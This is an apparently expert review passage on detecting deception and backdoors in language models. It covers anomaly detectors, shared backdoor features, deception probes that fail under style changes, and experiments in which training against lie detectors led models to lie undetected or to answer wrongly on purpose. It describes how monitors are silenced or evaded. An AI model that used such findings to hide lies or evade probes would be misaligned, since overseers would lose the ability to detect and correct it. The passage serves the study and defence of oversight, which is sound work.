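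Averaged over the tasks, the Mahalanobis distance reached an AUROC of 0.816 on Mistral and 0.741 on Llama. The local outlier factor, which compares the density of activations around a new activation with the density around its nearest neighbours, did slightly better at 0.846 and 0.762. Another method reached 0.936 and 0.791 by also searching the whole batch of unlabelled test prompts for directions with more variation than in the trusted set. Because it needs the whole batch, this method could help a developer who reviews a log afterwards but couldn't stop the first odd answer.

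These averages combine very different results. On the five arithmetic tasks, the mean over all detectors ranged from 0.864 to 0.971, and the best detector on each task scored at least 0.976. On sentiment, the mean was 0.488 for Mistral and 0.528 for Llama. On a task about city populations, it was 0.909 for Mistral but 0.494 for Llama. Some of Llama's other low scores aren't a fair test of the detectors, because Llama never learned to treat the two kinds of names differently on those tasks. But it did learn to do so for sentiment and population, and the detectors still did only about as well as guessing.

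High scores can also mislead. Mistral largely failed to learn the faulty rule for modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock), yet the detectors had a mean AUROC of 0.878 on that task. They must have been responding to some other difference between the prompts, perhaps the names. A developer who looked only at the AUROC would have wrongly concluded that the detectors had caught the model using the faulty rule.

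Johnston and colleagues also measured how far apart the normal and quirky activations were at each layer:

$$S = \frac{\lVert \mu_{\text{normal}} - \mu_{\text{quirky}} \rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma)}$$

*S* is the squared distance between the two groups' average activation vectors, divided by the total variance of all the activations. No Mahalanobis detector did well when *S* was below 0.01, and few did badly when it was above 0.1, so the detectors mostly worked when the two groups were far apart on average.

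Running several of these detectors has limited benefit because they tend to do well and badly in the same places. Across tasks and layers, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis detector had a correlation of 0.97 with that of the local outlier factor, and 0.99 with that of a detector that counts internal features never active on trusted examples. If one of these detectors misses a mechanism, the others will probably miss it too, so any of them would make a poor held-out detector for a model trained against another.

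The correlation with attribution detectors was only 0.60. These detectors use estimates of how much each part of the activations affects the answer. They were worse overall, but sometimes did modestly better than chance where the activation detectors failed. Simply combining the two kinds didn't raise the average score.

### Backdoors that use ordinary circuits

Anomaly detection assumes that a backdoor makes the model process its input in an unusual way. But a backdoor might instead activate mechanisms that the model uses for ordinary inputs. In *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026) examined this possibility in Gaperon, a family of models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Gaperon's developers planted harmless triggers during pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text. One sequence of three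 Latin words makes a Gaperon model switch from English to French, and another makes it switch to German.

Lasnier and colleagues looked for the attention heads that carry information about the trigger. Attention heads are the parts of each layer that move information from one token to another. They ran English passages followed by either the real trigger or a fake one, also made of three Latin words. For one head at a time, they replaced its output in a fake-trigger run with its average output from the real-trigger runs, and measured how much more probable the first token of the French or German continuation became. A large increase meant that the head carried information about the trigger. They used the same procedure without any trigger to find the heads that normally carry the language of a text, comparing French or German passages with English ones.

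This gave them ten leading trigger heads and ten leading language heads for each language. They measured the overlap with the Jaccard index, the number of heads on both lists divided by the number on at least one. If the lists share *x* heads, the index is

$$J = \frac{x}{20-x}$$

The overlap index between the two lists of ten heads ranged from 0.18 to 0.43 across models and languages, or three to six shared heads. For two random lists, the expected index is below 0.01. The most strongly shared head in each model also produced similar outputs for a trigger and for ordinary text in the same language, although the match was weak for French in the smallest model.

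Lasnier and colleagues conclude that looking for unusual activations has a blind spot for such backdoors, but they didn't run an anomaly detector, so this is a prediction. Even at the highest overlap, four of the ten leading trigger heads were not among the leading language heads. Information about the trigger also forms within the first quarter of the layers, and a detector might catch the model recognising the Latin words there even if the later switch to French looks normal. Detection would depend heavily on the trusted set, because the switch might not stand out if the set contained plenty of French, while even ordinary French processing would look anomalous if it contained only English text.

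It is also unclear how much the models depend on the shared heads. When the researchers disabled these heads, the models became worse at predicting German continuations, but the 8- and 24-billion-parameter models predicted French about as well as before. Lasnier and colleagues suggest that these two models have other ways to produce French because they saw so much of it in training. The researchers leave open whether harmful backdoors also reuse existing circuits. Multilingual models already switch languages, so that behaviour may be especially easy for a backdoor to reuse.

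### Do different backdoors have something in common?

If backdoors tend to use the same parts of a model, a defender could monitor those parts directly. Mahmoud, Kassem and colleagues (2026) report evidence of such shared parts in *Shared Latent Structures Enable Unified Backdoor Detection and Mitigation in LLMs*. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that represent each activation vector as a combination of a few active features out of many thousands. They ran the same triggered prompts through a clean model and a backdoored one, then ranked the features by how much their average activity differed between the two models.

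The researchers did this for three backdoors in Qwen3-8B. One made the model comply with dangerous requests, one made it refuse to work without a password, and one made it reply with a fixed threatening sentence. Five features were among the ten most changed for at least two of the three backdoors. With about 65,000 features in total, this overlap is very unlikely to be chance. But some features may shift after almost any fine-tuning, and those would also recur across backdoors.

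A stronger test is to change the features and see how the model's behaviour changes. Mahmoud and colleagues did this with backdoors they had not used to choose the features. Suppressing one feature cut the success rate of a backdoor that made the model misjudge sentiment by 96%, and of another that made it give harmful advice to users in a certain country by 79%. Amplifying a different feature produced the same two behaviours on 89% and 78% of prompts with no trigger. However, no single feature controlled every backdoor. The effects were also weaker when the attacker had edited the weights directly instead of fine-tuning the model, with no feature reducing the success rate by more than 42%.

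The researchers trained a classifier on ten features from the backdoor for dangerous requests, then applied it unchanged to the other backdoors. It detected them only modestly well, with AUROCs from 0.601 on Llama 3.1 8B to 0.807 on Gemma 3 12B. The best single feature for each model did better in most cases, with AUROCs between 0.697 and 0.868, but a defender would need labelled backdoor examples to know which feature to pick.

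This classifier learns from a known backdoor, so it isn't an anomaly detector, and it relies on unknown backdoors being similar. Learning from a known backdoor may answer the problem that Lasnier and colleagues raise, because even an ordinary feature of the model is useful to watch if it is more active when a backdoor fires than at other times. Mahmoud and colleagues used public sparse autoencoders that others had already trained for these model families, so the shared features are probably ones the models normally use. They didn't test the classifier against an attacker who tries to avoid those features, and they acknowledge that their findings could help someone do so.

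### From planted backdoors to deception that arises by itself

The best results in this field come from models that researchers modified on purpose, and the modification may itself make detection easier. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) covers 33 models of up to 32 billion parameters, each fine-tuned for one narrow purpose. An automated agent compared each model's activations on seemingly unrelated text before and after fine-tuning, and could identify what the fine-tuning was for. According to the paper, these traces are artificially strong. Ordinary post-training combines many kinds of data and goals, and would probably leave much weaker and more scattered signals. The paper recommends that researchers who build such models mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the intended behaviour.

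The same concern applies to Anthropic's sleeper agents, on which a probe made from two short texts had an AUROC above 0.99. Anthropic got good results with several base models and triggers, and with models that insulted the user or wrote unsafe code. But *Detecting strategic deception with linear probes* suggests that these models may have been too easy to detect. Similar probes did worse in later tests on other models, which fits this suspicion. Johnston and colleagues built one from common misconceptions and their corrections, and it averaged only 0.642 on the quirky Mistral models. Mahmoud and colleagues recreated Anthropic's probe with 50 new yes-or-no questions and tried two versions on their own backdoors, with AUROCs from 0.396 to 0.739. Neither test exactly repeats Anthropic's, because the behaviours, the models and the probes' source texts all differ, but if all planted misbehaviour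 shared a common signal, these probes should have done better.

A planted backdoor can also be harder to find than natural deception would be. ARC points out that using backdoors as a stand-in for deceptive alignment amounts to treating the training process as an adversary. Keenan and colleagues trained their hidden model to look normal to a detector. Ordinary training has no such aim, so their result is weak evidence about deception that arises when training doesn't involve a detector. It is much more relevant to a developer who trains against a detector, because penalizing the detector's score puts similar pressure on the model, whether or not anyone wants it to hide.

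Failures on planted backdoors are therefore easier to interpret than successes. If a detector can't pick up that a model is treating software engineers differently, a lack of alerts from it shouldn't be taken as evidence that a model is safe. Catching a fixed tag is less informative, because deception is likely to be much harder to detect.

The biggest difference between planted backdoors and deceptive alignment may be what the trusted set contains. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows the trigger and can be sure the trusted examples don't contain it. But even on trusted examples, a deceptively aligned model might reason about whether it is being trained, and an anomaly detector would then learn that reasoning as normal. A backdoored model also has to check every input for its trigger, but when the trigger appears, Keenan and colleagues' models do something that never happens in the trusted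 set. A deceptive model that stops cooperating could still be using the same knowledge and planning as before, and only reach a different conclusion.

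## Do deception probes fail even when nobody trains against them?

Like the anomaly detectors that missed the contextual backdoor, deception probes can fail on models that nobody has trained to evade them. If a probe misses half of a model's lies both before and after training, those misses don't show that the model has learned to hide. Researchers therefore need to know how probes perform on models trained without a probe.

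### A change of style

In *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs*, Kumar (2026) studied four Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters. Kumar used one system prompt to instruct the models to answer factual questions honestly and another to instruct them to answer falsely, then trained probes on the activations at the last token of each answer. On new questions of the same kind, the probes had AUROCs of at least 0.998.

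Kumar then asked the models to write in eight styles, including pirate talk, slang, poetry and formal academic prose, and collected 200 honest and 200 deceptive answers in each. The probes had been trained only on neutral prose. Their average AUROC over the eight styles was 0.652 for the smallest model, 0.759 for the model with 4 billion parameters, 0.609 for the one with 12 billion and 0.485 for the largest, which is slightly worse than guessing.

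Kumar's explanation is that telling a model to be honest or deceptive also slightly changes the wording of its answers, and the probe learns these differences. A style instruction overwrites them, and larger models follow such instructions more thoroughly. This can happen without an attack on the probe, since an ordinary user might well ask for an answer in slang.

To fix this, Kumar added answers in four of the styles to the fitting data and tested the new probe on the other four. On the largest model, it reached an AUROC of 0.983. Comparing this with 0.485 is misleading because Kumar also moved the probe from layer 27 to layer 34. A probe fitted on neutral prose at layer 34 shows how much the move may have contributed.

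| Probe on the 27-billion-parameter model | Layer | Average AUROC on the four unseen styles |
|---|---|---|
| Fitted on neutral prose | 27 | 0.485 |
| Fitted on neutral prose | 34 | 0.921 |
| Fitted on neutral prose and four styles | 34 | 0.983 |

Changing the layer produced most of the recovery, and adding styles produced the last 0.06. The added styles helped most with sarcasm, raising the AUROC from 0.793 to 0.932. Both layers separated neutral answers almost perfectly, so a developer who tested only on neutral prose would have had no reason to prefer either layer.

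Even a probe that still works after a change of style may not be detecting lies. Between 29% and 41% of the answers that Kumar collected under the deceptive instruction may not have been lies, because the model gave the correct answer anyway. The probes detected these answers as well as they detected the real lies. On the 4-billion-parameter model, for example, the AUROC was 0.999 for these answers and 0.998 for the real lies. The probes were evidently detecting the instruction to deceive, whether or not the model followed it. Kumar suggests that such a probe could still be useful for monitoring intent.

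### Truth or the prescribed answer?

Kumar could tell the instruction to lie from the lie itself because the models sometimes disobeyed. If they had lied every time they were told to, the two would have coincided in every example. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, built a game in which this kind of overlap is complete. A system prompt gives the model a secret, such as whether a flag is on. The user then claims to be an ally or a rival and asks about the secret. The model is supposed to tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite.

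| Who asks | Is the flag on? | Prescribed answer | Score if the probe tracks the truth | Score if the probe tracks the prescribed answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ally | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 |
| Ally | No | No | 0 | 0 |
| Rival | Yes | No | 1 | 0 |
| Rival | No | Yes | 0 | 1 |

A developer who has never caught the model lying can fit a probe only on the ally conversations. In those conversations the true answer and the prescribed answer are always the same, so the labels are identical whichever one the probe is meant to recognise. Jayabahu calls this perfect aliasing. Neither the fitting data nor a test on more ally conversations can show which of the two the probe has learned.

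The rival conversations can settle it, because there the two answers are always opposite. Whenever a probe ranks a pair of rival cases correctly by one standard, it ranks them wrongly by the other. For any probe tested on rivals, therefore,

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{prescribed}} = 1 - \text{AUROC}_{\text{truth}}$$

A supposed truth probe with an AUROC of 0.1 predicts the prescribed answer with an AUROC of 0.9, so the low score doesn't show that the activations no longer encode the truth.

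Jayabahu used reinforcement learning, without any probe in the training, to train Gemma 2 9B on the game until it lied to rivals in every test. The model answered with one of two letters whose meanings changed from trial to trial, so that the letter alone wouldn't give away the answer. A truth probe fitted on ally conversations at the last layer had an AUROC of 0.006 on rivals, averaged over three training runs. The truth was still readable from the same activations, since a probe fitted on conversations with both allies and rivals had an AUROC of 1.000. The ally-fitted probe had also ranked rival cases perfectly at earlier layers, and its ranking reversed only in the later ones.

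The comparison is somewhat unfair to the ally-fitted probe, which had about half as many examples as the mixed probe and no labelled lies. But a monitor for a model that has never been caught lying wouldn't have labelled lies either. The system prompt also states the secret, so the mixed probe may simply have detected a copy of it. In a harder version, where the model had to work out the secret by comparing two quantities, a mixed probe still reached 1.000 in the deeper layers of a Gemma model, but none of the models Jayabahu tested lied reliably.

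It's also unclear whether the trained model used the information that the mixed probe detected. When Jayabahu added the probe's direction to the activations of the Gemma model that always lied to rivals, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. A probe can recover a fact perfectly from activations even if the probe's direction has little influence on the answer.

A probe can reverse under aliasing, but it doesn't have to. Two other models learned to give every rival the same answer, whatever the secret was. Truth probes fitted on ally conversations did not reverse on these models, with AUROCs of 0.815 and 0.969. A developer with only ally conversations couldn't have predicted which models would reverse the probe.

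Probes fitted on honest and deceptive instructions have a milder version of the problem, and Jayabahu gives a formula for its size. Let *d*ₕ be the share of lies under the honest instruction and *d*ₐ the share under the deceptive one. If both instructions appear equally often, the label "told to deceive" agrees with the label "lied" in a share of cases equal to

$$\gamma = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[(1-d_h) + d_a\right]$$

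If Kumar's models never lied under the honest instruction and lied 59% to 71% of the time under the deceptive one, the labels would agree in about 80% to 85% of cases. The rest are failed lies, which let Kumar tell the two readings apart. If a model is perfectly obedient, γ is 1 and there are no such cases. Developers can calculate γ from the model's outputs alone, before fitting a probe.

### One probe or several?

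Even a probe with the right labels may recognise only some kinds of deception. Natarajan and colleagues looked for a pair of instructions that would produce a better probe than the standard pair. They had Claude write 57 new pairs, including 16 that each targeted one kind of deception, such as bluffing, concealment or lying under pressure. They compared the resulting probes on the ten datasets where the standard probe had averaged 0.689.

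The single probe that did best on a separate validation set had an average AUROC of 0.721. Choosing the best targeted probe for each dataset raised the average to 0.797. The largest gain came on lies about known facts told under pressure, where the probe for pressured lies raised the AUROC from 0.374 to 0.697. But the researchers chose these probes after seeing the results, and the best of many probes will look good partly by luck.

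To check for this, they chose the best targeted probe on one half of each dataset and tested it on the other half. It ranked first again in 45% of cases, compared with 6.25% expected by chance, so the ranking was partly real. They also generated a new dataset for each of the 16 kinds of deception. The probe designed for each kind beat the standard probe on 12 of the 16 datasets but was among the best three on only eight. Knowing which kind of deception to expect therefore helps, but not reliably.

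In one example from the paper, a system prompt tells the model to protect Boeing's reputation, and a customer asks whether the company knew about software problems before two fatal crashes. The model answers truthfully. The standard probe flags the answer as deceptive, while a probe aimed at outright lies classifies it as honest. Natarajan and colleagues suggest that the standard probe may be flagging the model for telling the truth when its role calls for a lie. That would resemble the prescribed-answer reading in Jayabahu's game, although Jayabahu warns against assuming that the same overlap exists in other researchers' data.

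A defender may need fewer than sixteen probes, because six of the targeted ones, including those for evasion and exaggeration, gave similar scores (average correlation 0.85). But Kumar's results suggest that kinds of deception can also differ greatly, especially in larger models. On statements that contradicted the model's own beliefs, a probe fitted on role-play had an AUROC of 0.854 in the 4-billion-parameter model and 0.222 in the 27-billion one. Refitting probes at the layer that worked best for the new kind of deception didn't help on average.

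### Fine-tuned lie detectors

In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a more flexible detector than a linear probe would generalise better, by fine-tuning models to answer whether they had lied. These detectors aren't probes, because they output their answers as text and training them changes the model's own weights.

The researchers, who published their results on Anthropic's Alignment Science blog in August 2026, collected lies by first asking a model a question neutrally. They then asked it again under pressure, for example by giving the model the role of a company spokesperson. If the second answer contradicted the first, they treated it as a possible lie and had GPT-5 check it against the known facts. They used twelve settings, including denying an ability the model has, agreeing with a user's mistake, and inventing a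 reason for an answer. They gathered about 200,000 labelled examples from eight model families.

Fine-tuning Gemma 3 models on half of the kinds of lie raised the AUROC from 0.60 to 0.95 on those kinds. On the other kinds, the AUROC reached only 0.70 to 0.75, barely better than asking the model before fine-tuning. Adding more datasets to the training data didn't help, and neither did further training.

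The detectors transferred mostly between settings that looked alike. One trained on a model's false claims that it couldn't make pictures out of text characters also worked when the model played chess badly on purpose. In both settings, the model pretended to lack an ability. Detectors trained on factual lies didn't transfer to role-play. Hopkins and colleagues conclude that the detectors learned what each setting looked like rather than what the lies had in common.

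They offer three possible reasons. The model may not know why it gave an answer, in which case it can't learn to report the reason. Some supposed lies may be reflexes, such as agreeing with a user when unsure. Or playing a role may temporarily change what the model believes, so an answer that contradicts an earlier one might not be a lie. In the last two cases the labels would be wrong, and GPT-5's review changed about a quarter of them. The experiment therefore can't show how well a detector trained on reliably labelled lies would generalise.

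Hopkins and colleagues acknowledge that probes might still do better. But their result makes it unlikely that linearity is the main obstacle, since a much more flexible detector had the same trouble with unfamiliar lies. A special detector may be unnecessary for a large model on this kind of test, since Qwen3-235B had an AUROC of 0.98 to 0.99 when the researchers simply asked it about its lies.

### Where probes worked

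Probes have done much better when the model's intention was explicit. The standard probe of Natarajan and colleagues had an AUROC of 0.984 on a game in which the prompt tells the model to lie. The probes in *Strategic Dishonesty Can Undermine AI Safety Evaluations of Frontier LLMs* flagged nearly all of the fake harmful answers, which the models had also been instructed to produce.

In the same work, the researchers compared their probes with GPT-5, which read the models' written reasoning for signs of deception. They used the arithmetic problems with harmful themes and measured the F1 score, which is high only if a detector catches most deceptive answers and most of its alarms are correct. On QwQ-32B, the probe and GPT-5 both scored 96%. The researchers suspect that GPT-5 did well because QwQ-32B wrote out its plan to deceive. This may have helped the probes too, because they averaged over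 the reasoning. The probes' low scores on the smallest models are hard to interpret, because two of those models gave only four deliberately wrong answers each.

The researchers also tested the probes on models that were not instructed to deceive. They fine-tuned QwQ-32B and Qwen3-32B to get harmful-sounding arithmetic problems wrong on purpose. The training did not involve a probe, so neither model had any incentive to evade one. On QwQ-32B, the probes still separated deliberate errors from honest answers. On Qwen3-32B, they raised false alarms because the fine-tuned model could plan to mislead in its reasoning and then give the correct answer. As with Kumar's failed lies, the probes seem to have detected the intention to mislead more than the outcome.

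### What would count as evidence of hiding?

Suppose a developer trains a model with a probe in the loss or the reward, and the probe's AUROC falls from 0.95 to 0.70. Before concluding that the model learned to hide from the probe, the developer should fine-tune a second model the same way but without the probe in the loss or reward, then test the same probe on it. If the AUROC there is 0.80, a drop of 0.15 would have happened anyway, and only the remaining 0.10 could be due to training against the probe.

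The drop from ordinary training can be very large, and it can be sudden. Jayabahu cites work by Taufeeque and colleagues in which four models were trained with reinforcement learning on coding tasks, with no probe in the training. Deception probes then averaged an AUROC of 0.376 on data from other domains, though results varied widely. In three of Jayabahu's own training runs with Llama 3.1 8B, the truth probe at the last layer had an AUROC of 1.000 until the model was lying to at least 90% of rivals. In two of those runs, it fell below 0.1 within two checkpoints of its first drop. Probes at middle layers stayed between 0.86 and 1.000 throughout. If the training loss had included a probe, the collapse at the last layer would have looked like evasion.

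The developer also has to make sure that the two models behave alike. On Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu's truth probe had an AUROC of 0.000 after reinforcement learning but at least 0.985 when a prompt told the original model to lie. But the prompted model lied to only 73.5% of rivals and sometimes gave allies wrong answers, so the gap may have come from that difference in behavior rather than from the training itself. When Jayabahu compared eight pairs of other models in which both members always told allies the truth and always lied to rivals, the AUROC was 0.000 for both members of every pair.

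Matching two models on how often they lie isn't enough to make a comparison fair. The two models that gave every rival the same answer appeared to lie about half the time, but only because that answer was false in about half the cases. Jayabahu recommends calculating the lying rate separately for each true answer, which would reveal this. Two models could still lie on different questions, but a developer can reduce this problem by comparing the probe's scores only on questions where both gave the same answer.

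Finally, the developer should run the old probe and also fit a new one to the trained model. The new probe needs labelled examples of both honesty and deception, because a probe fitted only on honest behaviour could have the same ambiguity as the ally-fitted one.

| Old probe | New probe | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Works | Works | The old probe still tracks the behaviour |
| Fails | Works | The signal is still readable, but the old probe misses it |
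| Fails | Fails | The signal has gone, or a linear probe can't read it |
| Works | Fails | Something went wrong in fitting the new probe |

If the old probe fails and the new one works, the developer still needs to compare the result with the ordinarily fine-tuned model to tell whether the pressure caused the change. The new probe may still be a poor monitor, because it may work only on the kinds of lie it was fitted on, as Hopkins and colleagues' detectors mostly did.

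Fitting a new probe for each prompt can produce differences in detection scores that don't reflect differences in the model. Jayabahu tried 15 wordings of the instruction to deceive rivals on the same Llama model, without changing its weights. With a new probe fitted on ally conversations for each wording, AUROCs on rivals ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. A single probe, fitted with one wording and reused on the other 14, stayed between 0.875 and 1.000. For one wording, the new and reused probes both classified every held-out ally case correctly, but their AUROCs on the same rival cases were 0.080 and 0.986.

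An unchanged probe can also give misleading results. When Jayabahu applied mixed probes from the game with a stated secret to the version where the model had to work the secret out, the AUROC fell as low as 0.282. New probes on the same model reached 1.000. The developer needs results from both the unchanged and the new probes, preferably over several training runs, because some setups vary widely between runs. Jayabahu's probe on an instructed Qwen model with 7 billion parameters had AUROCs of 0.205, 0.479 and 0.531 in three repeats of the same experiment. With a model like that, a single fall from 0.53 to 0.21 after training against a probe would not be evidence of hiding.

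## Can a model be trained on a detector's verdict and stay readable?

Several research groups have used a detector in training to improve a model's behaviour, then tested whether the detector still worked. The model became more honest in some experiments and learned to lie undetected in others. The difference seems to depend largely on how much reward the model received for an undetected lie.

### Rewarding good corrections

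Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, trained Gemma 3 12B to produce fewer hallucinations, which are false claims presented as fact. They all work at Goodfire, which sells interpretability tools and so has a commercial interest in a good result. They asked the model for long answers on subjects such as law, biology and history. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a more capable model with web search, picked out the factual claims and labelled each as supported or not. The researchers used these labels to fit two monitoring probes, one that finds claims in an answer and one that estimates whether a claim is false.

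When the monitoring probes flagged a claim, the model had to decide in a separate conversation whether to keep, retract or correct it, and then write any retraction or correction. Two further probes, one for retractions and one for corrections, graded the result by reading the activations of a frozen copy of the original Gemma. The researchers multiplied the probe's score by the frozen copy's ratings of how legible and relevant the text was, so that strange text couldn't earn a high reward through a high probe score alone. Grading this way cost about $3,800 for the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

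The full system produced 58% fewer hallucinations than the original Gemma model, but only 10 of those percentage points came from the trained model making fewer false claims on its own. Another 35 points came from inserting corrections into the answer as the model wrote it, which made it more careful in the rest of the answer. The remaining 13 came from the corrections fixing or withdrawing false claims. The original model produced roughly 31% fewer hallucinations when the researchers gave it the same monitoring probes and inserted its own corrections. Much of the benefit therefore comes from using the probes while the model runs, which puts no training pressure on them. The trained model's answers contained 63.4 checkable claims on average, compared with 63.6 for the original model, so its 10-point improvement did not come from saying less.

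The reward probes still worked after training, though Prasad and colleagues tested this on only one training run. When the probes read the trained model's own activations, the system picked corrections that were about as successful as when they read the frozen copy. Goodfire's *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay on the company's plans, claims more broadly that the probe used for rewards can still detect hallucinations in the trained model. But the probe that detects hallucinations was not used for rewards. On the trained model, 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false, and it caught 56% to 61% of the false claims. Its AUROC of 0.94 on the original model is a different measure, taken under easier conditions, so these figures don't show whether training made the probe worse.

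Gemini also judged the final answers, so a consistent mistake in its judgments could have affected both the probes and the measured improvement. The researchers checked samples by hand to guard against this.

They conclude that the model found it easier to learn the desired behaviour than to evade the probes, but accept that this could change with more training. The model had little to gain from evasion, because a false correction that fooled the probe earned no more than a true one. *Hallucination-Aware Multi-Agent RAG via Internal Attention Rewards* (2026) describes a reward that leaves even less to gain. It combines a penalty for hallucination risk, which a detector estimates from the model's attention heads, with a score for how closely the answer matches a known correct one. A false answer would therefore lose marks even if it fooled the detector.

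### When an undetected lie earns more

*Preference Learning with Lie Detectors can Induce Honesty or Evasion* (Cundy and Gleave, FAR.AI, 2025) studies a much less favourable incentive. In its hypothetical setup, a developer relies mostly on cheap labellers, who prefer a lie to the truth if they don't notice it is a lie. The developer also has a few expensive labellers who can recognise lies, and uses a lie detector to decide which answers they review.

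Their dataset contains about 65,000 questions, each with some background facts, a truthful answer and a deceptive one. In one example, the facts include a fault that made an app recommend unsuitable content to children. When the finance chief asks whether anything unusual has happened, the truthful answer describes the fault and the deceptive one denies it. The detector was a linear probe on the original Llama 3.1 8B, fitted on 5% of the data. The researchers simulated labellers' choices on the rest. The simulated labellers preferred the lie in about 73% of pairs where the detector didn't flag it, but usually preferred the truth where it did.

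They then trained Llama on these choices in two ways. In direct preference optimisation (DPO), the model learns from the pairs of answers already in the dataset. In GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to each question, and a reward model trained on the labellers' choices scores them. The table shows three of the trained models.

| Model | Share of lies the detector caught during labelling | Share of the model's answers that were lies |
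|---|---|---|
| Original Llama | No detector | 22% |
| Trained with GRPO | 95% | 8% |
| Trained with GRPO | 57% | 93% |
| Trained with DPO | 82% | 15% |

With GRPO, lying rose abruptly once the detector's catch rate fell below about 70%. The trained models then lied in most of their answers, and the detector missed nearly all of these lies. With DPO, lying increased only gradually and stayed below 25% at realistic catch rates. Cundy and Gleave attribute the difference to exploration. Under GRPO, a model tries several answers to the same question and gets a score for each, so it can learn which lies the detector misses. DPO offers only one lie per question, which makes it hard to tell whether the detector missed that lie because of its wording or because of the question. DPO was safer here, but it didn't improve honesty much, since the original model already lied in 22% of its answers.

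The third influence was the penalty for drifting from the starting model. GRPO maximises

$$J = R - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_0)$$

where *R* is the reward and the KL divergence *D* measures how far the trained model's probabilities π have moved from the starting model's probabilities π₀. The number β sets how much this distance costs. With a detector that caught about 70% of lies, a strong penalty brought lying close to zero, while a weak one led to undetected lies in about 90% of answers. Those lies also became repetitive, with nearly identical openings. The penalty mattered much less when the detector caught about 90%. In this experiment the starting model was mostly honest. A penalty for leaving a deceptive starting model would presumably preserve the deception.

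A better detector helped, but the incentive to lie remained because the few lies that escaped detection earned the most reward. The detector plausibly helped because the reward model was trained on too few of these lies to learn what they had in common. When Cundy and Gleave gave the reward model more exact information about the reward each answer had earned, the detector's catch rate had to be about 15 percentage points higher before the trained models became mostly honest. Larger models generally learn from fewer examples, so a detector that catches over 90% of lies, as the researchers recommend, may not be enough for them. However, the researchers' tests with models of 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters showed no clear trend with size.

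The detector caught about 68% of lies at a false-positive rate of 0.1% and about 91% at 1%, but catching more than 99% required a false-positive rate above 10%. False alarms cost money when a labeller reviews them. In a cheaper variant, the researchers skipped the review and penalised every flagged answer. This worked about as well at catch rates between 80% and 90%, but in preliminary runs lying became more common again at higher catch rates. They suspect the penalised honest answers gave the reward model extra information about what the detector responds to.

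All the detector scores in this study came from the original model's activations, as they would with a frozen copy. The trained models therefore evaded the detector through the text they wrote, which a frozen copy can't prevent. For the model in the table that lied 93% of the time, most lies scored below the labelling threshold. But many still scored well above honest answers, so a lower threshold could have caught them, again with more false alarms.

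### Fixed probes and refitted probes

In these two studies, the probes supplied rewards or labels, and no gradients flowed through them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), by researchers in Zurich and Tübingen, instead backpropagates the penalty through a probe on the model being trained. It also tests Nanda's fear that repeatedly refitting the probe during training, unlike keeping it fixed, will leave a model that no new probe can read.

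The researchers started with two models that comply with dangerous requests: a Llama 3 8B from which they had removed the tendency to refuse, and an early Mistral 7B. The only training signal for better behaviour came from a probe for harmful content, and a penalty discouraged drift from the original model on ordinary requests. In some runs they kept the probe fixed. In others they updated it after every training step or fitted a new one. At the end, they fitted a new linear probe to each trained model to see whether harmful content was still readable.

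| Treatment of the probe | Harmful answers after training | New probe's AUROC on Mistral | New probe's AUROC on Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | Common | 0.88 | 0.89 |
| Fixed | Still common | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Updated after each step | Much rarer | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| New probe after each step | Much rarer | 0.88 | 0.90 |

Training against a fixed probe brought the penalty to zero, but the models' average harmfulness stayed above 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. The activations for harmful and harmless answers had both shifted in the direction that lowers the probe's score. Suppose harmful answers score 3, harmless ones score −3, and the alarm threshold is 0. If training lowers every score by 5, the scores become −2 and −8. The alarm never sounds, but harmful answers still score higher than harmless ones, so the AUROC is still 1.0.

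This explains why updating the probe helped. The researchers refitted it on the same labelled examples, using the model's current activations. If all activations move together, the refitted probe's boundary moves by the same amount and the penalty returns. Training then has to lower the penalty in some other way, such as by making the model give fewer harmful answers.

A silenced detector can thus have a high AUROC. Similarly, Wehner and Fritz suspect that the penalty in their toxicity experiment lowered the scores of toxic and harmless replies alike. A developer can check for this by resetting the threshold on examples known to be harmless, without needing new examples of the bad behaviour. In the numerical example, any threshold between −8 and −2 would make the detector work again.

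Scores can also drift past a threshold when a model isn't trained against the probe. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) describes a probe whose positive scores mean that a problem contains enough information to derive its answer. It reports ten runs of reinforcement learning, with rewards based on checking answers, after which the average score for underivable problems was between +2 and +13. At the old threshold, the probe would have classified a typical underivable problem as derivable. It still ranked the problems well, with AUROCs from 0.92 to 0.99, because derivable ones averaged +22 to +27. A developer who sees alarms stop after training against a probe therefore needs an ordinarily trained model for comparison here too.

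The Zurich and Tübingen researchers also trained Qwen3-14B against probes for dishonesty, updating the probes throughout training. They tested it on 100 prompts from MASK, a benchmark that pressures a model to contradict what it believes. One prompt demanded an article proving that Tyrannosaurus rex never existed. The original model wrote it, while the trained model objected that the dinosaur was real. The honesty score rose from 0.47 to 0.63 with a single linear probe and to 0.75 with several linear probes at each layer. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because the researchers used the same benchmark to pick the most honest version of each model. With 100 prompts, each score has a standard error of about 0.05, but chance alone is unlikely to explain the largest gain.

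### Does this answer Nanda's fear?

New probes on the trained Qwen models had AUROCs of 0.98 to 0.99, compared with 0.99 before training. Together with the results on harmful content, this is the best evidence so far that a developer can refit a probe during training without making the model unreadable. But the runs lasted only 50 steps for harmfulness and 30 for honesty, and Nanda's fear is about what happens when this kind of training continues. When the researchers fitted a new probe from scratch at every step, some later layers became harder to read.

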